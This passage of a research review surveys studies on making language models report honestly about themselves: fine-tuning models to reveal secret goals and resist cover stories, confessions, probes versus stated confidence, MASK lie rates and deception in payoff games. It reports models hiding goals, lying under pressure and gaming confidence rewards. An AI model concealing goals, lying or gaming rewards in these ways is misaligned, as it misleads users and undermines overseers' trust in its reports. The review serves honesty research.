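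The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite much higher prices, or getting a student to reveal an email address. They instructed it to keep the goal confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Under more open questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

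When the trained model's instructions included a harmless goal to offer as a cover story, it used that story in only 10–32% of interrogations, and on three of the four tasks it revealed as much of the real goal as before. But it still completed the secret goals about as often as the original model.

Some of this openness may come from the model becoming less obedient to its developer. The developer had told it to keep the goal secret, and fine-tuning reduced how often it followed the developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%. The researchers think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

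Further experiments support Marks's claim that training has to correct reports that would otherwise be dishonest. When the researchers showed the model the wrong answers but trained it only on the admissions, most of the benefit disappeared. Before this training, GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that figure to 72%. Training on both the wrong answers and the admissions therefore seems to create some dishonesty and then correct it.

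Another experiment separated accuracy from honesty. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version of the training data, the model said that its usual answer was false, which was accurate but contradicted what it appeared to believe. Training on this version produced almost no openness about secret goals. In the other version, the model said that its wrong answer was true, and training on this restored much of the openness.

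That result matters for rewarded confessions because a judge normally rewards accuracy. If a model sincerely believes something false about its own work, rewarding the accurate report may train it to write something it doesn't believe. OpenAI found that most failed confessions come from confusion, which suggests that such cases are common among the remaining errors. No one has yet tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect as the supervised examples.

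### The cost in wrong answers

A model trained to give wrong answers keeps giving them. In a 2026 follow-up to *Spilling the Beans*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on factual questions that the original model could answer. The version from the earlier paper got 43% wrong, and a new version trained on similar data got 48% wrong. The original model got 9% wrong when asked again.

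Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by using mistakes GPT-4.1 makes on its own. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. They trained one version of the model on its own wrong answers and another on wrong options it never chose. Training on its own mistakes kept the model's error rate at 11%, but its new honesty barely extended to other situations.

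In one test, Chaurasia and colleagues told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked it whether the answer was true. Its score was the percentage of wrong answers it called false minus the percentage of correct answers it called false. The version trained on options it never chose scored 48 points, while the version trained on its own mistakes scored 5, no better than the original model. The gap between the two versions was also large on tasks with secret goals.

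Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether admitting its own mistakes fails to teach a model to stop lying because the model believes those mistakes. They compared training on mistakes the model made rarely with training on mistakes it made most of the time. The results were nearly the same, and both worked much less well than training on answers the model never chose. The model trained on its own mistakes was nevertheless more willing to disown its own answers than the model trained on answers it never chose (47% compared with 27%), so readiness to admit an error on familiar questions was a poor sign of honesty elsewhere. All of these results come from one closed model and mostly from one run per version.

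A developer can avoid the wrong answers by leaving the working model unchanged and fine-tuning a copy to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. *Spilling the Beans* tested this. The copy detected secret goals almost as well, but it revealed fewer details and failed to resist the cover story on at least one task.

### A separate channel for honesty

Both fine-tuning and confessions might work by making the whole model more honest. OpenAI hopes instead to create a kind of output in which the model is honest even if it would mislead the user elsewhere. There is some reason to think this is possible, because models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they plan to cheat, then conceal it in the answer.

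Marks's group at Anthropic trained models to report on themselves in the ordinary chat format. This raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. Three of those settings used models that had been trained to lie. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this work as evidence that general honesty training can improve self-reports.

The group then tried to create a separate channel, marked by special tags, in which the model should always be honest. They trained the model to write in an unusual style inside the tags. They also trained it to lie in ordinary replies while telling the truth about the same questions inside the tags. None of this worked better than training the ordinary replies to be honest and adding the tags only when asking for a report. Inside the tags, the model repeated the lies it told elsewhere.

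Marks still thinks such a channel is possible, and Barak is cautiously optimistic because of the results with confessions. Researchers could directly test whether the special format helps by asking for the same report as an ordinary follow-up question and checking whether the answers are just as good.

*Split Personality Training* proposes a stricter separation. It puts the honest persona in a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model works, so training it can't change the model's answers. Confession training updates the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle make the answers worse. But sharing weights also gives the confessing model access to the internal state it had while answering. Barak and colleagues think this may help it report what happened, but they haven't measured how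 much it helps.

### Would a larger reward help?

OpenAI hasn't published results for different sizes of confession reward, and no later study found so far reports any. The share of training spent on confessions would also matter, but *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* notes that OpenAI didn't specify it.

The most closely related experiments vary the reward for an honest verdict or for giving up. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by falling back whenever its chance of success is below c.

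The first experiment used a small network, not a language model, trained to find its way through mazes. Reaching the exit earned 1 point, and going to a nearby safe square earned a fallback reward. With one standard algorithm, the network stopped using the safe square when the fallback reward was 0.1. At 0.2, it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it always went to the safe square instead of trying to solve the maze.

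The reward was correct in the sense that a skilled network would have earned the most by solving the mazes. But a beginner with a 10% chance of success does better by taking 0.3 points for certain, and once it stops trying, it can't learn. The usual update also gets weaker as one outcome takes over. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) ln p(success) + c ln(1 − p(error)),

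which becomes very negative when success becomes rare. Take a minimal model with one adjustable number for each outcome, which falls back 98% of the time and otherwise succeeds or errs equally often. With c = 0.4, the new formula pushes it towards success about 100 times as hard as the usual one does.

With this formula, language models learned to abstain selectively. Arora and colleagues trained one model with five values of c and added to each problem a sentence describing how cautious to be. At the most cautious setting, the model's error rate on AIME competition problems was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for success. The share of problems it solved was 3.1 percentage points lower.

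Confessions don't carry the same risk of collapse, because a model confesses after it answers and doesn't have to choose between the two. But rewarding confessions could encourage false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's coding models called correct programs buggy when the reward for a proven bug was too high. This happened because each update that made a model more likely to call a faulty program buggy also made it more likely to call other programs buggy. The researchers measured the strength of this effect before training and correctly predicted that it would become harmful at a reward ratio of about 2.2.

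Multiplying OpenAI's confession reward wouldn't change that ratio, because accurate reports of success and failure would still receive the same reward. Increasing the reward only for admissions of failure would change it.

A study of reward size would need nearly 50 training runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, if confessions varied between runs as much as admissions did in the main experiment by Feng and colleagues. Rewarded confessions may well vary less than those unrewarded admissions, in which case fewer runs would be enough.

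## Are models more truthful when nothing is at stake?

Models make fewer false statements when a prompt gives them nothing to gain from deception, but their unrewarded answers are still often overconfident. Probes, which estimate from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right, are usually better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Rescaling the stated confidence removes much of that advantage. In one comparison, a model trained with a reward for accurate confidence did slightly better than its probe once researchers rescaled its stated confidence. Announcing payoffs in a prompt can improve answers, but the one model tested with extreme payoffs didn't respond as a calculation of those payoffs would suggest.

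### Asking neutrally and under pressure

The MASK benchmark, the source of the definition of lying used earlier, tests whether a model contradicts its own answers under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.

One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Other prompts ask about the same claim neutrally. The model answers a direct question three times and, if the claim is yes-or-no, two related questions as well. If all these answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares them. If the response to the first prompt contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

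Ren and colleagues published lie rates for ten leading models in early 2025. The rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model they charted was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Some later models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished examples and reports how often a model doesn't lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

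But newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

The leaderboard scores also overstate how honest the models are, because evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief both count as not lying. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25–35% of responses. A model with a score of 95% may therefore have stated its belief in only 60–70% of cases.

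MASK doesn't measure how often models lie in ordinary use. Its contributors wrote the prompts to get a set of older models to lie, and some prompts directly tell the model to assert a falsehood. A model that lies on those prompts may be following the instruction rather than responding to stakes.

MASK also treats a model's neutral answer as honest, so it can't test whether that answer is honest. A model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest. Ren and colleagues found some support for their assumption when they followed GPT-4o's responses with a question designed to remove the pressure. The model's replies about whether it had lied matched MASK's classifications in 83.6% of cases.

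### Removing the payoff

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) changed the stakes more directly. A model chose between two actions, A and B, and sent a message to another player, who then made a choice. The researchers did not tell the model to deceive, and they counted a message as deceptive if it misstated the model's action.

In the competitive game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a misleading message could help the sender. In the cooperative game, both players did best by coordinating. In a third version, every outcome was worth zero points. A fourth used the competitive payoffs, but the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect the outcome. The table shows the number of deceptive messages out of 144 trials.

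| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | All payoffs zero | Message too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 |

Across all eight models, 19% of messages were deceptive in the competitive game, compared with 6% when nothing was at stake and 4% when the message came too late. So the models were more truthful when deception couldn't benefit them. But 15% of messages were deceptive in the cooperative game, where misleading the other player should rarely help, so some of the false messages were probably mistakes. Llama 3 70B misstated its action in 22% of trials even when every payoff was zero.

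A reminder that lying is morally wrong halved the number of deceptive messages in the competitive game, from 217 to 108. The reminder worked much better on some models than others. GPT-4 Turbo stopped deceiving altogether, while Llama 3 70B still deceived in 58 trials.

All of these models are now old, and the points existed only in the prompt. The points also rewarded success in the game, which lying helped achieve, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when honesty is rewarded.

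### Telling a model how answers will be scored

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models how many points each kind of answer would earn. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as always telling the truth. When a model said it didn't know, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was right.

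In one test, GPT-5 mini answered questions from PopQA, many of which are about obscure facts. Adding the payoffs for answering and abstaining to its other instructions lowered the share of questions it answered from 76% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 43% to 36%. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate, counting best guesses as well, fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Learning about the payoffs therefore improved the model's reports, whereas people in the urn experiment reported less truthfully when they knew the details of the payment. But the model's payoffs didn't depend on the confidence it stated, so it had no reason to misstate it.

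Changing individual payoffs gave odd results. The second column below shows the probability of being right above which an answer earns more points, on average, than "I don't know".

| Points for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
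| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

With a penalty of 100 points, the model should have answered only when almost certain, but it behaved as it did with a penalty of 1 point. When "I don't know" earned 40 points, it should never have answered, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. The model apparently treated a reward for abstaining as a cue to be more careful, without calculating what each choice was worth.

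Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number changed almost nothing. A risk-neutral reporter would behave this way, but so would a model that largely ignores the payoff amounts.

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the list of principles did more than the reward for abstaining to improve the choice of which questions to answer. Asking a model to be truthful can evidently help more than announcing a payoff. No study found so far has told a model that a scoring rule will grade its confidence and then varied the prize. Such a study would be the closest counterpart to the experiments on people.

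### Offering money for admissions

In May 2025, two researchers offered language models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. A model's share depended on how important and convincing its evidence was compared with that of the other models. The models could also say how they wanted the money spent.

The researchers sampled each model five times. Most models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, denied being misaligned. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a fault once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times. The faults included making up facts and producing biased content or propaganda on request. The researchers paid for all six reports but considered the faults minor.

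During testing, the prompt began with a note that no one would pay the reward, and the models seemed to respond much as they did without the note. The offer had no obvious effect, although the researchers didn't formally compare the responses or vary the amount. The reward may not have motivated the models, or they may have had nothing more serious to report.

The payment rule was also poorly suited to eliciting honest reports. It paid for evidence that was more impressive than other models' evidence, which encourages exaggeration in the same way as a forecasting contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output included the same criticism and listed the model's response to the incentive among its faults. A larger prize under the same rule would have increased the incentive to exaggerate.

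### How a probe is trained and read

A developer can also try to learn what a model represents without relying on what it writes, usually with a linear probe. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained one as follows.

1. They had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions, reasoning before each answer.
2. For each response, they recorded the model's activations at one layer, just after the reasoning and before the answer. These activations form a long list of numbers, h.
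3. Another model compared each answer with the answer key and labelled it right or wrong.
4. They fitted a weight for each number in the list, so that a weighted sum separated right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. The formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
5. They chose the layer and other settings on separate trivia questions, then froze the probe and applied it to new ones.

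The model doesn't change during this process, and nothing it writes earns a reward. To read the probe, the researchers calculate p from the activations for a new response. A p of 0.7 means that answers with similar activations in the training data were right about 70% of the time.

A probe can estimate whether a model's answer will be right before the model has written anything. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that probes on activations at the end of the question could predict fairly well whether a forecast would be right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes and stated confidence before and after the model solved a problem, and found that simple linear probes worked better than more complicated ones.

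The probe's labels record whether each answer was right, not whether the model believed it was. Suppose a model is sincerely certain of many false claims about obscure towns. The probe could learn that answers about such towns are right only 40% of the time and give a figure of 40%, even though the model has no doubt about them. That figure would be accurate about the answers but a poor guide to the model's belief. A gap between the probe and the stated confidence therefore doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything.

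### Probes against stated confidence

Xi and colleagues compared their probe with the confidence stated by the same model, Qwen3-14B. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence. The probe's training questions came only from the first set.

| Question set | Answers that were right | Gap, stated confidence | Gap, probe |
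|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence was far too high, especially on difficult questions, even though no one had rewarded it for accurate confidence or put it under pressure. The probe's smallest gaps are about half the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reached by rewarding accurate stated confidence, though their models and questions were different.

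A small gap alone doesn't show that a method can detect errors. On SimpleQA-Verified, a method that gave every answer a score of 6.6% would have no gap. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On EntityQuestions, the probe reached 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

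Sarfati and colleagues made similar comparisons on five models, including one trained with rewards for accurate confidence. The forecasting tasks concerned real events, and the maths tasks came from American competitions.

| Model and task | Gap, probe | Gap, model's output | AUROC, probe | AUROC, model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
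| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.083 | 0.270 | 0.894 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-8B with rewarded confidence, maths | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.929 | 0.865 |

For forecasts, "output" means stated confidence, and for maths it means the best available measure based on what the model wrote. The AUROC figures for maths use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The 0.270 gap uses those probabilities after rescaling, and the 0.125 gap uses rescaled stated confidence.

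The last two rows come closest to answering this section's question. The method of Ma and colleagues, which trains the answer and the confidence separately, supplied the reward for accurate confidence. After that training, the model's rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, but the probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So rewarding accurate confidence can bring a model's reports about as close to its actual success rate as a probe does, and the probe remains useful.

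The comparison is incomplete because the untrained model's row doesn't include the confidence it would have stated if asked a neutral question. It also uses only one model and 580 responses to 145 maths problems.

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts as well as the probe did, and the two differed only in calibration. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Since only the scale was wrong, a developer can correct the reports by relabelling 93% as 70%.

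Rescaling also makes the comparison between a probe and a model's stated confidence fairer, because otherwise only the probe is fitted to thousands of labelled answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares both kinds of measure before and after rescaling. Before rescaling, a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.198 (lower is better), compared with 0.222 for the best measure based on the model's outputs. After rescaling, the scores were 0.184 and 0.187, so the probe's lead almost disappeared.

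Xi and colleagues argue that a rescaling fitted to one set of questions rarely works on another. They cite Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence partly reflects a decision to commit to the answer, and rescaling cannot turn it into a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

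Xi and colleagues also taught the model to state the probe's estimate by replacing the stated confidence in its own responses with the probe's figure and fine-tuning the base version of the model on the result. On the three question sets not used in training, the average gap fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Supervised examples were enough, with no reward for the report. Using the model's measured success rate on each question as the target worked less well, even though that rate was a better estimate of accuracy. They think a model can more easily learn to state something its activations already encode.

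### What unrewarded reports can miss

The probe in the trivia experiments mostly detected which questions the model could answer. When a question had both right and wrong responses, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65, so choosing the response with the highest probe score was hardly better than taking the most common answer. A probe may track how familiar a topic is to the model, which often goes along with being right but doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct.

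For example, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B wrongly said York, rather than Glasgow, with 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was lower, but it still gave York a 66% chance of being right.

Probes can also fail on new kinds of task. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to maths problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. A developer who wants reliable probabilities needs labelled answers from similar tasks, which are hard to get for a research plan or a claim about motives.

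*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on the labels used to test it. The researchers gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe trained to tell altered problems from unaltered ones had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer. Its signal was strong whether or not the model recovered from the error.

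This detected that something was wrong in the text, which was what its labels described, so a developer who called it an error detector would expect too much from it. The stated confidence was no more helpful, because it clustered at two values and answers with high and low confidence were wrong about equally often.

Probes can still reveal influences that a model doesn't mention. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. This shows that the activations reflected the article's removal, but it doesn't show that the model concealed the article's influence, because a model may be unable to report everything that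 affects its answer.

A model's answer to a neutral question still reflects all its earlier training, in which developers have usually rewarded helpful, confident or agreeable responses. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its welfare, the concern the model expressed most often was whether its self-reports were valid. It frequently noted that it might answer positively only because its training had taught it to. Past rewards may have produced such answers even though no one rewards the model during the interview.

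The same problem affected Africa and Ting's experiment, in which models gave themselves high grades even when the grade didn't count. Removing a reward takes away one reason to distort a report, but models can still misreport out of habit or by honest mistake. A probe also stops being reward-free once developers use its output as a training reward, because training then favours whatever activations the probe scores highly.

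### A test with a known probability

Most of these comparisons use questions where nobody knows the model's true chance of being right. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the urn task from the experiments on people. The design below is this report's own suggestion.

A researcher could tell a model that an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones and that a computer will draw one at random. The model would then guess the colour and state how likely its guess is to be right. If it guesses red, the correct figure is 80%. This self-report has a known answer, and since the model has read the numbers, it is unlikely to make an honest mistake.

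The researchers would then compare several methods on the same urns, using copies of one model:

- a neutral question that mentions no score or prize;
- a prompt that explains the Brier score and offers a small prize, or one a hundred times as large;
- copies trained on other questions with different reward weights for stated confidence;
- a probe fitted to the untrained copy's activations, with labels that show whether each guess matched the ball drawn.

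For each method, the researchers would measure how far the report q is from the known probability p. Under the Brier rule, the expected loss from misreporting is exactly (q − p)², so they can calculate it without drawing a ball. They would need to repeat questions only to find out how much the reports vary. Detecting the difference between reports of 80% and 90% from outcomes alone takes about 250 draws, as calculated earlier.

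The researchers should report bias and random error separately, because a method can reduce one while increasing the other, as hypothetical payments did in the dice experiment.

Different distortions would change the reports in different ways. Hedging would pull them towards 50%, while training that divides rewards by their spread might push them towards 0% or 100%. To look for confidence reward hacking, in which a copy learns to answer wrongly on purpose, the researchers could use an urn with many colours, the most common making up 30% of the balls. If the Brier term counts double, guessing a colour that isn't in the urn, with 0% confidence, earns more on average than making the best guess with an honest 30%.

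The prompt gives the number of balls of each colour, so a probe could do well by reading those numbers from the activations, whatever the model represents about its own guess. A harder version would test the probe better by making the model calculate a probability that isn't in the text, such as the chance that two balls drawn in a row have the same colour. But the model could then make honest errors in the calculation, so researchers would also need the easy version, where a wrong answer would point to distortion in what the model states rather than a miscalculation.
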